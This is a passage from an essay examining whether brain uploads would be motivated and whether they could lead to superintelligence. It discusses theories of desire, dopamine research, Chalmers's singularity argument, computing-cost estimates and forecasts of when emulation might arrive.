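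This reply succeeds against one version of Mandelbaum's argument. Mandelbaum at one point supposes that the biological theory is true only of phenomenal consciousness, and that copying the wiring might capture the rest of cognition. In that case an upload would lack only feeling, and would still have beliefs and motives and act on them.

Mandelbaum's own assumptions support Hanson here. To give uploading its best chance, Mandelbaum grants that mental events are physical and that a computer could calculate whatever neurons do. Suppose a curious chemist stays in the laboratory until midnight. If her feeling of curiosity keeps her there, it does so through physical events in her brain, and a detailed enough program would calculate the effects of those events. The upload would stay until midnight too, whether or not it felt curious. If the feeling has no effect on what she does, losing it can't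 make the upload lazy.

### The dynamo and the sloth

In Mandelbaum's other version of the argument, the upload behaves differently from the original. He used the example of a "dynamo" whose copy is "a sickly sloth" to raise doubts about identity, but his former student, commenting on Hanson's post, pointed out that it describes a difference in behaviour. The student complained that Hanson had answered a claim Mandelbaum never made, namely that a connectome-only upload would be functionally indistinguishable from a person.

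Hanson and Mandelbaum are mostly talking about different things, as with the word "upload" itself. In the ranking from the Future of Humanity Institute's roadmap, Hanson starts with an emulation that can do a person's job, and Mandelbaum doubts that engineers will get that far with a wiring diagram.

Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional tests to guide complex “fidelity“ tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, see no fundamental reason why a simulation with enough biophysical detail couldn't behave indistinguishably from the original brain. That may well be true, but an employer who has just bought an upload still wouldn't know from this whether it has enough detail. Hanson could say that a sluggish copy isn't an emulation, but the employer would still own it.

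His methods of management wouldn't help her much either. Pay motivates only someone who wants something. Choosing the keenest of a thousand copies is pointless if they all come from one scan and share its faults. Speed would make up for some of the loss. If the copy did a tenth as much work as the original in each hour it experienced, then at the thousandfold speed Moravec imagined it would still do a hundred times as much per calendar day. But speed wouldn't help a copy that gave up whenever a problem became difficult, because it would only give up sooner.

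### Whether a motive has to be felt

Whether having a motive involves feeling, as premise 4 claims, depends on what a desire is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the example of Nora, who wants tea. She will typically make herself a cup, enjoy the thought of it, feel its absence and keep thinking about it. Theories of desire disagree about which of these effects is essential to desire.

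The most widely held theory defines desire in terms of action. In its simplest form, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that bring it about. By that definition, a woman who tends to stutter wants to stutter, so philosophers usually say instead that to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one *believes* will bring it about. Pettit (1998), in *Desire*, remarks that such an account characterises desire by its function and "not by the presence of any particular feeling".

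On this theory, an upload that reliably did what the original would have done to get tea would want tea. It would also have beliefs. Mandelbaum is right that if beliefs and desires are defined partly by each other, a system may be unable to have one without the other. But then an upload whose states interacted in the right way would have both.

The philosopher Declan Smithies defends nearly the opposite view in *A Hedonic Theory of Desire*. He holds that to desire something is to feel, or be disposed to feel, pleasure when you imagine it or displeasure when you imagine not having it. One of his arguments is that this explains how we know our own desires. You can find out whether you want another glass of wine by imagining having one and noticing how you feel, without watching whether you reach for it.

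He also uses an example from the philosopher Warren Quinn, in which an odd state makes a man turn on any radio he sees is off. The man doesn't want to hear music, news or anything else, and he takes no pleasure in the thought of a radio being on. Smithies thinks the man is motivated to turn on radios but has no desire to. Galen Strawson's Weather Watchers are the reverse case. They are intelligent creatures, rooted to the ground and unable to act, who enjoy the thought of sunshine and dislike the thought of rain. They seem to have desires about the weather even though nothing disposes them to do anything about it.

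If Smithies is right, an upload without feelings would have no desires, however it behaved. He concludes more generally that desire can't be defined purely functionally unless pleasure can be too. Mandelbaum needs a theory of this sort, but this one doesn't establish his conclusion that an upload would do nothing, because it separates desire from motivation. The man with the radios acts without wanting anything, and an upload could design computer chips in the same way. Mandelbaum needs motivation itself to require feeling, and his only support for this is that motivation seems to feel like something in us.

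Experiments on rats also suggest that motivation and pleasure can vary separately. Smithies describes work by the neuroscientist Kent Berridge, who changed the animals' dopamine levels. Rats with extra dopamine ran faster towards sugary food but licked their lips no more often when they ate it. Some ate food they appeared to find disgusting. Rats with very little dopamine showed hardly any interest in food and might starve unless fed, yet they showed the usual signs of pleasure when given sugar. *Mechanisms of Body Weight Fluctuations in Parkinson’s Disease* also reports that mice without dopamine still strongly prefer sugar to water.

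These results count against the idea that the pleasure of eating drives an animal to eat. They don't show that motivation can exist without any feeling, because a rat running towards food it dislikes may feel a strong urge to reach it.

Peter Carruthers takes one of the positions in between in *Pleasure and Desire*. He agrees with Smithies that desire is built out of pleasure, but he thinks pleasure is the brain's way of representing that something is valuable to the organism. Pleasure in this sense can be unconscious, as when the gut sends reward signals about sugar and fat to regions deep in the brain. On his account, an upload might have desires without feeling them if it copied the brain's valuing system.

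According to Timothy Schroeder's theory, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, to desire something is to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning, which in our brains involves dopamine. A creature could therefore have desires without being able to move or feel. But a connectome-only upload with fixed synapses couldn't learn from reward, so on this theory it would have no desires even if it were conscious. Engineers could in principle add the missing plasticity rule.

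### What AI agents show

Present AI systems might seem to refute premise 4, since they pursue goals and nobody has established that they feel anything. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, gives the example of Claude, Anthropic's language model, which seemed to want to send appreciative emails to famous computer scientists.

Whether it really wanted to is disputed. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers avoids the dispute by describing such systems as having quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system quasi-desires something if we can interpret its behaviour as showing a desire for it. Congdon explains that some philosophers offer the same definition as a theory of real belief and desire, whereas Chalmers only stipulates what "quasi" means. Hanson's fake motives are much the same as quasi-desires. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein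 and Levinstein ask instead whether language models have genuine beliefs and desires. They look for the answer in the models' internal representations and dispositions to act, neither of which is a direct test for feeling.

AI agents are strong evidence against premise 4 only if they feel nothing, and Schwitzgebel argues in *AI and Consciousness* that experts don't know whether these agents feel anything. Someone who thinks all motivation is felt could say that the agents either feel something or aren't really motivated. If they aren't, motivation in this sense matters less, because an agent can complete a task without it.

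Mandelbaum has another possible answer, because he allows that a machine can act because somebody gave it a goal. He says this of Bostrom's paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI that turns everything it can into paperclips. Developers train AI agents to pursue goals, so the agents are consistent with premise 1.

They do weaken premise 2. Developers have given language models goals by training them, without understanding in detail how the finished networks work. Engineers might be able to train an unmotivated upload similarly, by rewarding useful output and letting its synapses change. Mandelbaum would be right that this goes well beyond uploading a connectome. The training might also damage the skills that made the original worth copying, and training doesn't always produce the goal developers intended. But it would give engineers a way to influence a giant calculator without first understanding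 how it works.

### What might happen if the chemistry were missing

Mandelbaum's argument is strongest as a prediction about behaviour. If engineers leave out what makes people energetic and persistent, the copy may lack those traits. This prediction doesn't depend on any theory of consciousness, and experiments can provide evidence for or against it.

Some of the most relevant evidence comes from mice that Zhou and Palmiter genetically engineered to be unable to make dopamine. According to *Reward circuitry dysfunction in psychiatric and neurodevelopmental disorders and genetic syndromes*, the mice seemed normal at birth, but they gradually moved and ate less and died at about three weeks old. Treatment with L-DOPA, which the body turns into dopamine, kept them alive and feeding normally. Restoring dopamine to 10% of its usual level in the striatum, a region involved in movement and reward,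 was enough to achieve this.

A mouse may therefore be unable to keep itself alive because it lacks one chemical, which is close to what Mandelbaum fears for uploads. Whether these mice lose their motivation is less clear. After 72 hours without L-DOPA, the mice in *Light/dark phase-dependent spontaneous activity is maintained in dopamine-deficient mice* started eating about as often as normal mice and ate for about as long each time, but ate less food. The researchers concluded that the mice still wanted to eat. Dopamine also affects movement, and these mice had trouble with hard food, so some of what looks like apathy may be physical difficulty.

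An upload without the right chemistry would not necessarily be inactive. A modeller who has only the wiring must still decide what the dopamine neurons do to their targets, and a wrong guess could make the upload restless, reckless or incoherent. In Minnick and colleagues' fly model, for instance, the smell cells were too active. The evidence is much stronger for Mandelbaum's claim that behaviour may go wrong than for his suggestion that uploads would do nothing.

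Engineers could probably repair the worst failures. An upload that sat still all day would obviously be faulty, and they could add a variable for dopamine and try again. The result with 10% of normal dopamine suggests that a rough value might be enough for basic drives such as hunger, but it is less likely to sustain the interest that keeps a particular chemist working on one problem for six years. If her upload worked steadily but lost interest after two years, its employer might not realise that anything was missing.

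## Whether human-level uploads would lead to superintelligence

If engineers get the chemistry right, and an uploaded chemist works as long and as well as the original would have, the world has one more chemist. Superintelligence requires minds better than any human's, and it isn't obvious how a method for copying human minds would produce them.

### Chalmers's argument

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, sets out the case for an intelligence explosion step by step and gives brain emulation a large part in it. He calls a system AI if it is at least as intelligent as an average human, and AI+ if it is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, his term for superintelligence, is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He first argues that there will be AI:

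1. The human brain is a machine.
2. We will be able to emulate this machine before long.
3. If we emulate it, there will be AI.
4. So there will be AI before long, unless something stops us.

He uses "before long" to mean within centuries. The things that might stop us, which he calls defeaters, include wars, shortages and a decision not to try.

Chalmers supports premise 1 by noting that every organ seems to be a system of parts that obey physical laws. For premise 2, he argues that a computer could simulate those physical processes as closely as we like. This shows that emulation is possible in principle, but not that anyone can collect the data it requires. Premise 3 is nearly true by definition, because he measures intelligence only by behaviour. He can therefore set aside Searle's and Block's doubts about consciousness, since a machine that acted superintelligently would transform the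 world whether or not it felt anything.

Chalmers also argues that because evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, engineers should be able to produce it too. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, which responds to 26 commentaries on his article, he decided that emulation should be his main argument and evolution a secondary one. Doubts about uploading therefore weaken his case for AI. But someone who expects developers to reach human-level AI through machine learning doesn't need the emulation argument and can start from the next step of his argument.

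### Why a better scan doesn't make a cleverer person

Chalmers argues that AI will lead to AI+ if people create it by an extendible method, meaning one they can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. They will soon improve the method, and the improved method will produce AI+. Most software development is extendible, because programmers can nearly always make the next version better.

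A method of making intelligent beings is extendible if improving the method produces more intelligent beings. Chalmers notes that having children isn't extendible, since better sex wouldn't produce genius babies, and he says that brain emulation isn't obviously extendible either. Suppose a poor scan of a physicist produces an upload that keeps losing track of conversations. A better scan would fix that, but even a perfect scan would only make the upload as intelligent as she is. Scanning the best physicist in the world wouldn't produce AI+ either, because AI+ has to be more intelligent than any human.

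Chalmers concludes that emulation "will not on its own suffice for AI+" and that another method would have to supplement it. He seems to have made the same point in a talk that The New Atlantis reported, where he named simulated evolution as the most plausible route.

The last part of Chalmers's argument, from AI+ to AI++, has the same difficulty with uploads. He supposes that the first AI+ is more intelligent than its creator by some amount *δ*, and that each generation designs a successor at least *δ* more intelligent than itself. Enough generations produce superintelligence. If the creator is a human and the machine is a perfect copy of that human, *δ* is zero and the series never starts.

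He still expects emulation to help. Engineers might run uploads faster or in large groups, modify them, or study them to learn how minds work.

### Speed

An upload running at 1,000 times human speed would do a year's thinking about a problem in 8.8 hours.

Chalmers stipulates in his article that a system which only runs faster is no more intelligent than before. But when the AI researcher Drew McDermott doubted that AI++ was possible, Chalmers replied that speed and numbers alone might come close to it. He imagined a being that did in one second what the hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project did in five years, and thought it would be at least as far beyond us as we are beyond dogs.

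Five years contain about 158 million seconds, so each genius would have to think 158 million times faster than a person. Thinking was also only part of the Manhattan Project, which had to build factories and produce uranium and plutonium. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, describes the general problem, which he takes from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues. If a fraction *p* of a job goes *s* times faster and the rest goes no faster, the whole job goes

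1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times faster. Suppose that designing a new computer chip is nine-tenths thought and one-tenth waiting for a factory to make samples. Uploads that think 1,000 times faster would finish the project only 9.9 times sooner, and infinitely fast ones only 10 times sooner. Mathematicians and programmers spend less time waiting for the physical world, so speed would help them more.

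### Numbers

A thousand copies of an engineer can divide up a large project, but they are less useful for finding a new idea. Suppose a problem needs an insight that any one engineer has a 1% chance of having. If 1,000 different engineers work independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^1000, or more than 99.99%. If they are instead copies of one engineer and all think alike, they succeed or fail together, so the chance stays near 1%.

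Real copies would fall somewhere in between, since they would start to differ as soon as they had different experiences. Their employer could also train them differently, or pay to upload different people. A large and varied group of excellent scientists might well achieve things that no individual could. Whether the group counts as superintelligent depends partly on the definition, but its members would still be human minds, with whatever limits all human minds share.

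### How many uploads the world could run

Running uploads faster or running more of them takes more computing power. An informal estimate from 2026 suggested that one upload running at human speed would need between 10,000 and 40,000 H100s, Nvidia chips widely used for AI. The detailed calculations behind the estimate are rough, and an AI model wrote most of them.

The estimate starts from a model in Zanichelli and colleagues' report on brain emulation, with 86 billion neurons, each divided into five compartments, and 170 trillion synapses. It adds long-term plasticity so that the upload can learn. A simple program would update every synapse 10,000 times a second. Since most neurons fire only a few times a second, the estimate instead uses a program that updates a synapse only when a signal reaches it. Memory is then the main constraint, because the chips must hold the state of every synapse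 and each H100 holds 80 gigabytes.

The lower two figures also assume that engineers can delete the weakest synapses without harm, which nobody has shown for a realistic brain model. The last two columns are based on a forecast of AI chips equivalent to 40 million H100s worldwide at the end of 2026, and on a rental price of $2 per chip per hour.

| Case | Memory (million gigabytes) | Chips per upload | Uploads on all the world's AI chips | Cost per hour |
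|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 1 | 10,000 | 4,000 | $20,000 |
| Central | 2 | 20,000 | 2,000 | $40,000 |
| Pessimistic | 3.5 | 40,000 | 1,000 | $80,000 |

The same 20,000 chips could perhaps run an upload at up to five times human speed. Going much faster is difficult because the chips simulate the brain in steps of 0.1 milliseconds and have to stay synchronised. At 1,000 times human speed, they would have to finish each step in 0.1 microseconds, and light travels only 30 metres in that time. Programmers might ease this limit by synchronising the chips less often, since signals in a real brain also take time to arrive. But the largest simulation so far, which used 14,000 chips and much simpler neurons, ran at about 1/120 of the brain's speed.

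On the central figures, all the AI chips in the world could therefore run 2,000 uploads at five times human speed, which would do 10,000 years of work each year, as much as the workforce of one large company. At Moravec's speed, a thousand uploads would do a hundred times as much.

Each hour of an upload's work would cost at least $8,000, compared with about $200 for a senior human employee. The 20,000 chips needed to run the upload could instead run between 1,250 and 2,500 copies of a leading AI model.

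An upload that must track neuropeptides and the chemistry inside each cell will need more chips than this, and one with much simpler neurons may need far fewer. Hanson's calculation assumed 10^15 instructions a second, 300 to 1,000 times less computing than this estimate. Better hardware would also reduce the cost, so large populations of fast uploads could still be possible. But the estimate shows that the first working upload wouldn't immediately lead to millions of others, even though people sometimes compare uploading to copying a file.

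### Improving a mind that nobody understands

If running uploads faster and making more of them isn't enough for superintelligence, engineers have to change the minds themselves. To do that deliberately, they need to understand how the brain works, which copying it did not require.

Igor Aleksander, one of the commentators on Chalmers's article, argued that designing a system more intelligent than humans would require complete self-knowledge and a complete psychology of thinking. Chalmers replied that engineers could first emulate a brain by brute force, then reach a theoretical understanding by experimenting on the emulation.

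Aleksander seems to ask for too much. Human intelligence evolved without anyone understanding it, and doctors used aspirin long before they knew how it worked. Engineers could do something similar with uploads because, unlike living brains, uploads could be copied and restored. They could change one thing in a copy, give it problems to solve, keep the change if it did better, and otherwise go back to the saved version.

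The number of possible changes limits what engineers could find by trial and error. Suppose an upload's program has 1,000 settings that affect the whole brain, such as how strongly each kind of receptor responds. Engineers alter one setting in each copy and test the copy for a subjective month, which takes six days at five times human speed. With 2,000 uploads, they could try raising and lowering every setting in less than a week. But many useful changes might work only in combination. There are 499,500 pairs of settings, and trying just one alteration of each pair would take about four years, using every AI chip in the world. The brain also has at least 10^14 synapses, so engineers could not find useful changes to particular circuits without some idea of where to look.

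Some gains in intelligence may be easy. The human brain had to fit through the birth canal and run on about 20 watts, but an upload has neither restriction. If extra neurons in some region would make people cleverer, engineers could add them without needing a bigger skull. They would still have to decide where to put the new neurons and what to connect them to.

Chalmers thinks a search by small steps is unlikely to get stuck at a design that no small change can improve, because there are so many possible changes to try and because designers can also skip the small steps and go straight to a promising design. The first reason applies to uploads, but the second applies only if somebody understands minds well enough to recognise a promising design before building it.

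Engineers would also have to choose a test for deciding which altered copies to keep. If they keep whichever copies solve puzzles fastest, they may gradually produce an upload that has lost its patience or its conscience. A month-long test won't reveal a change that makes someone paranoid after five years. Chalmers expects emulations to have much the same basic values as the people they came from, which he thinks may make them less risky than other kinds of AI. Each change made without understanding its effects would make those shared values a little less likely. If uploads can suffer, the failed versions might be people in distress.

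### Uploads that study themselves

Uploaded neuroscientists might work out the theory of the brain that their makers lacked. They could record every neuron in a copy of an upload, pause the copy in the middle of a thought, remove a circuit, and run the same moment again. Neuroscientists have never had this much control over an experiment, and it would probably speed up their work a great deal.

But complete access doesn't guarantee understanding. Jonas and Kording had all these advantages when they studied the simulated 6502 chip, and their methods still didn't explain how it worked. Uploads would also be no better at introspection than the original people were. A woman can't tell by introspection which of her neurons hold her knowledge of French, and her upload couldn't either.

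The uploads would need better methods as well as better data. They might find such methods, especially with thousands of researchers and a lot of subjective time. Superintelligence would then come from understanding the mind, and uploading would have provided a way to run the experiments and some of the researchers. Chalmers includes this among the ways emulation could lead to AI+. It is a reasonable hope, but the original promise of uploading was to reach superintelligence without having to understand minds.

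Uploads could also try to improve through ordinary education. After one of Chalmers's talks, a teacher in the audience suggested a parody of his argument. If we could train a superteacher, better than any existing teacher, she could train even better teachers, and there would be a teaching explosion. Chalmers answers that we may not know how to train the first superteacher, and that the limits of the brain may make each generation's gains smaller. AI designers can escape those limits by building something that isn't a brain. An upload has a human brain's design, so improving it may be more like teaching than programming.

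### Whether brain research would produce other AI first

Some opponents of emulation research argue that it would lead to a different kind of AI before anyone completed an upload. Researchers will gradually learn how neurons work and what rules govern changes in their connections, and AI developers can use each discovery as soon as it is available. If neuroscientists discovered how the cortex learns so much from so few examples, a company could put the method into an AI system the next month, without scanning anyone's brain.

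The AI developer also has an easier task, because she can use any learning method that works, while someone building an emulation needs the one the human brain uses. If neuroscientists recover only half of that method, the developer can fill in the rest with machine learning. If the person building the emulation did the same, the resulting mind might act like a person for half a minute and then gradually stop behaving like one.

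The history of AI gives this argument only limited support. In an informal tally of 20 important advances in deep learning, the 2026 estimate lists only two that neuroscience strongly influenced, the original idea of a neural network and the convolutional networks used to recognise images. Neuroscience weakly influenced five others and had no influence on the remaining 13, including the transformer, the design behind large language models. Perhaps neuroscience has contributed so little because it hasn't yet discovered how brains learn, in which case that discovery could still matter a great deal.

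How much developers would gain also depends on how engineers make the upload. If engineers can copy a brain without understanding it, they might learn very little, because a wiring diagram that nobody can interpret would be of little use to an AI company. If Byrnes is right that engineers must first work out the brain's learning algorithms, they will know how to build brain-like AI before they can copy a person. An upload would then probably not be the first human-level machine mind, and might have to compete with AI systems that are cheaper to run and easier to improve.

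### The complexity brake

Other critics doubt that there will be a singularity by any route, including uploading. In October 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves argued in *MIT Technology Review* that the singularity was not near. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* (2015), they thought that human-level AI would need suitable software as well as hardware. People could get the software by understanding the brain in detail, by duplicating brains, or by building something equivalent from scratch.

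Allen and Greaves thought a detailed understanding of the brain would take a long time because of what they called the complexity brake. In a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they wrote that the brain's structure is "getting harder" to understand "as we learn more", because closer study keeps revealing more variation between neurons.

Kurzweil believed that progress speeds up because each technology helps create the next, so the twenty-first century would see about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. In reply to Allen, he argued that the genome contains the brain's design, so the design can't hold more information than the genome does. Much of the brain's apparent variety must therefore come from repeating a smaller number of patterns, in his view.

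This is a fair reply if the goal is to discover the brain's general principles, but it doesn't help much with copying an individual. A woman's genome doesn't contain her memories or her knowledge of chemistry, so an upload needs far more information than the genome could hold.

Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, replies that the singularity doesn't require understanding, because scanning lets us simulate systems we don't understand. If he is right, engineers can avoid the complexity brake until they have a working upload. They would then run into it when they tried to improve the upload.

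The complexity brake therefore applies to uploading at some stage. It is a weaker objection to AI in general, because developers have since built very capable language models without understanding the brain in detail.

### Whether intelligence would keep growing

Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that machines may approach human intelligence, but he questions what would happen next. Chalmers relies on a proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation were 10% more intelligent than the last, 49 generations would be enough for a hundredfold increase. But if the gains started at 10% and halved with each generation, the total improvement would never exceed about 21%.

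Chalmers supports the thesis by arguing that a relatively small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was enough for Turing to design a computer, while the average person would design nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is one example from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were still available. He adds that greater intelligence may not bring greater design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but less able to design a computer.

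Thorstad also cites evidence that discoveries usually get harder. In the United States, each billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but fewer than one by the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling on schedule, but the productivity of the research behind it fell eighteenfold. If AI research followed the same pattern, a company might need eighteen times as many uploaded researchers to maintain the same rate of progress.

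In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, the technology writer Ramez Naam shows how quickly growth in intelligence could level off. Suppose a human team with a combined intelligence of 1 has designed an AI with an intelligence of 2, and that the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence. An AI of intelligence *I* can then design one of intelligence 2√*I*. The first AI designs a successor of about 2.8, a 40% improvement. That successor designs one of about 3.4, a 19% improvement, and the series never passes 4.

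The essayist Gwern quotes another version of the passage, in which the new AI is only 70% as intelligent as the one that designed it. The square rule gives this result if a team of intelligence 1 can design only a mind of intelligence 1. So the result depends on where the series starts as well as on the rule, and nobody knows the true rule. Copying would also help. If four identical AIs have four times the design ability of one, they can design a mind twice as intelligent as one of them could alone. Growth would then continue as long as more computers were available.

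None of this depends on uploading, but Thorstad considers uploads specifically in his reply to Bostrom. Bostrom models the speed at which an AI's intelligence grows as the effort put into improving it divided by the difficulty of improving it. He suggests that the difficulty might fall sharply after the first emulation, because engineers could simplify its model of neurons to make it run faster, and could emulate other people too. Thorstad accepts that the first improvements might come quickly, but sees no reason to expect them to continue until they produce superintelligence. He notes that Bostrom concedes that returns might soon diminish. Bostrom's two suggestions would make uploads faster or more numerous without making any single upload cleverer.

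Chalmers agrees that diminishing returns may be the most serious obstacle of this kind. He answers that even a limited increase in intelligence, combined with a large increase in speed, would have some of the effects of an explosion. This seems right for machines that can run very fast, but is less convincing for uploads limited to five times human speed.

### Prinz's argument from doom

The philosopher Jesse Prinz, another commentator, thinks the most serious problem for Chalmers is that disease, environmental destruction or weapons may end human life before anyone creates a singularity. Chalmers can accept this, because he claims only that there will be superintelligence if nothing stops us.

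Prinz also uses Bostrom's simulation argument. If a singularity is likely, it has probably happened already, and superintelligent beings have probably created many more simulated people than there were real ones. That would mean we are probably simulated ourselves. Prinz suggests that our creators would destroy us before we became a threat to them. Chalmers replies that they would probably run millions of simulations at once without watching them, much as scientists leave a program running overnight, and would have little reason to fear what happened inside.

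Ordinary disasters would prevent a singularity whether or not uploading worked. The simulation argument, by contrast, assumes that beings inside a computer could have experiences like ours. Someone who rejects conscious uploads on biological grounds can't use it against Chalmers, because on that view our experiences show that we aren't simulated.

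## What the objections do to predicted dates

Chalmers allows that brain emulation could take centuries to arrive, which would be too late for a forty-year-old who hopes to upload before she dies. Forecasters' dates range from the end of the 2030s to 2125. They disagree partly about how fast the technology will improve and partly about what would count as an upload.

### The forecasts and what each counts as success

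Kurzweil's dates are the best known. In *The Singularity Is Near* he expected computers to pass for human in conversation by 2029, and a singularity in 2045. He expected uploading by the end of the 2030s, meaning a copy with the person's whole personality, memory and skills. He kept 2029 and 2045 in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). He gets these dates by assuming that computing, and the technologies that depend on it, will keep improving exponentially. He expected tiny machines inside the living brain to do the scanning. Eth, Foust and Whale (2013) asked whether emulation was plausible by 2063, and found such probes to be one of the two most uncertain factors.

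Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, set out his assumptions so that other people could change them. His program generated 100,000 imaginary futures. For each one it drew at random the level of detail an emulation needs, a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion, the future growth of computing power, and the time that scanning and neuroscience would take. Emulation arrived when the slowest of the three requirements was ready:

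*T* = max(*T*(computing), *T*(scanning), *T*(neuroscience)).

Success meant emulating one human brain at normal speed. Of the futures in which this happened, a quarter had it by 2053, half by 2064 and three quarters by 2080.

The median depends heavily on how computing improves. An earlier version, with different data on computers, gave 2059. Hanson complained in *Computing cost floor soon* that this version assumed the cost of computing would approach a permanent minimum by about 2040. When Sandberg replaced this minimum with steady exponential growth, the median moved later, to 2115, because a single exponential curve fitted to the whole history of computing misses its speed-up after 2000.

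The objections to uploading matter most for the futures that the median date leaves out. In the main version of the model, computing never becomes good enough in 20% of the futures. Counting those as failures lowers the chance of an emulation by 2064 from 50% to 40%. The model also assumes that neuroscientists will eventually learn to turn a scan into a working brain. A 30% chance that they never will would lower the 40% to 28%. Sandberg doesn't think anyone can estimate that chance, and he warns against taking even the 20% too seriously.

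Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked neuroscientists for the years by which they were 10%, 50% and 90% confident that somebody would have emulated at least one member of a species. The median answers were 2075, 2125 and 2200 for a human, 2045, 2065 and 2095 for a mouse, and 2035, 2045 and 2055 for the worm *C. elegans*. Respondents chose from a short list of years on which 2125 came right after 2095, so the 2125 median is approximate. The emulation had to reproduce the original's internal causal structure so closely that its behaviour was indistinguishable from the original's. Despite this high standard, only about 10% of respondents thought there was less than a 10% chance that anyone would ever emulate a human.

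Schons (2026), in *Building Brains on a Computer*, is much more hopeful. He thinks researchers could accurately model a brain with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fly's, in three to eight years. If they succeed, he expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He based these dates on technology trends and dozens of conversations with experts. He calls them optimistic and says the human one could be 20 to 50 years too early, so his range extends to the late 2090s. Some of the people closest to the field have money in it. Zanichelli and colleagues disclose that Philip Shiu, who wrote the field's 2025 report with Schons and others, holds equity in Eon.

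| Forecast | What counts as success | Central date for a human | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, 2005 | A copy with one person's personality, memory and skills | End of the 2030s | None given |
| Sandberg, 2014 | One human brain running at normal speed, if anyone ever achieves it | 2064 | 2053 to 2080 (middle half) |
| Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, 2025 | Behaviour indistinguishable from the original brain's | 2125 | 2075 to 2200 (10% to 90% confidence) |
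| Schons, 2026 | A generic human brain that behaves like a real one | Late 2040s | Up to 20 to 50 years later |

Schons expects the first emulations to be "generic", combining data from many brains, so they would not preserve anyone's personality, including that of the woman of forty. He describes transferring a whole identity as a further step up "the speculation ladder". His forecast and the survey's are therefore less contradictory than they look, because a generic brain could be emulated in 2048 and a particular person faithfully copied in 2125.

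An informal essay, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, objects that expert forecasts are generally about "simulating the brain for a few seconds" rather than for a useful length of time. The criticism is fair to forecasts that use Zanichelli and colleagues' definition of a minimal emulation, which doesn't require learning. It is less fair to Schons, whose list of necessary components includes hormones, some cells that aren't neurons, and the changes that experience makes to the wiring.

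A looser standard for what counts as an upload gives an earlier date. If Eon's virtual fly was a real upload, as Andregg claimed, the first animal upload took place in March 2026, 19 years before the median neuroscientist expects a worm to be uploaded. No authority can settle which standard is right. Jeffrey Brown, a doctoral student who builds AI tools for brain mapping, told the McGovern Institute that scientists have no consensus on what "good enough" means.

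### How the level of detail moves a date

The 2008 roadmap from Oxford shows how much the computing power needed for an emulation depends on what the emulation must include. For each level of detail, it counts the quantities a computer would have to track and estimates the work of updating them. At level 6, which includes the chemicals in each part of each neuron, there are about 10^18 quantities. If each takes 1,000 operations to update and the computer updates it 10,000 times a second, the emulation needs 10^25 operations a second.

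The roadmap then works out when $1 million would buy that much computing. It uses two trends, in which the price of computing falls tenfold every 6.4 years for ordinary computers and every 3.7 years for supercomputers.

| Level | What it adds | Operations per second | Year, slower trend | Year, faster trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Firing neurons and changing synapses | 10^18 | 2042 | 2019 |
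| 5 | Ion channels, currents and voltages | 10^22 | 2068 | 2033 |
| 6 | Metabolites and neurotransmitters | 10^25 | 2087 | 2044 |
| 7 | Proteins and gene expression | 10^26 | 2093 | 2048 |
| 8 | How proteins fit together | 10^27 | 2100 | 2052 |
| 10 | Single molecules | 10^43 | 2201 | 2111 |

A project with $1 billion could start about 19 years earlier on the slower trend or 11 years earlier on the faster one.

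Suppose engineers plan a level 5 emulation and then discover that they also need the chemistry in level 6. They now need 1,000 times as much computing. Ten doublings multiply a quantity by 2^10, or 1,024, so a thousandfold increase takes about ten times the doubling time. If the computing that $1 million buys doubles every year, the discovery costs them ten years, and if it doubles every two years, it costs them twenty. More generally, if an emulation needs *k* times as much computing as expected and the doubling time is *D*, then

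delay = *D* × log₂ *k*.

The roadmap's trends have doubling times of about 1.1 and 1.9 years, so the delays are about 11 and 19 years, as in the table.

By this estimate, the chemistry inside neurons is a smaller obstacle than Mandelbaum suggests. An emulation at level 7 needs 10,000 times as much computing as one at level 5, which delays it by 15 years on the faster trend and 25 on the slower one. That delay could still matter a great deal to the 40-year-old woman.

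The calculation depends on the trend it assumes, and the faster trend has already failed. Under that trend, $1 million would have bought enough computing for a level 4 emulation by 2019. Schons estimates that a human-scale simulation with the simplest possible neurons would need 20,000 of today's GPUs (the chips used for AI), which $1 million would cover only if each GPU cost $50. The roadmap also expected processing power to be the hardest computing requirement to meet, but in such simulations today's chips spend most of their time moving data in and out of memory.

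Computing may not keep getting cheaper forever. In the main version of Sandberg's model, growth in computing eventually levels off, and an emulation that needs more than roughly level 7 will probably never be feasible. An emulation that needed level 8 would therefore arrive four or seven years later if the roadmap's trends continued, and might never arrive if they didn't.

### Why missing knowledge has no doubling time

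Forecasters can extrapolate computing power because they know roughly how much an emulation needs, how much is available now and how fast the supply has grown. Nobody can make the same estimates for knowledge of plasticity rules, because the next experiment may show that a rule neuroscientists thought was complete also depends on a hormone or on sleep.

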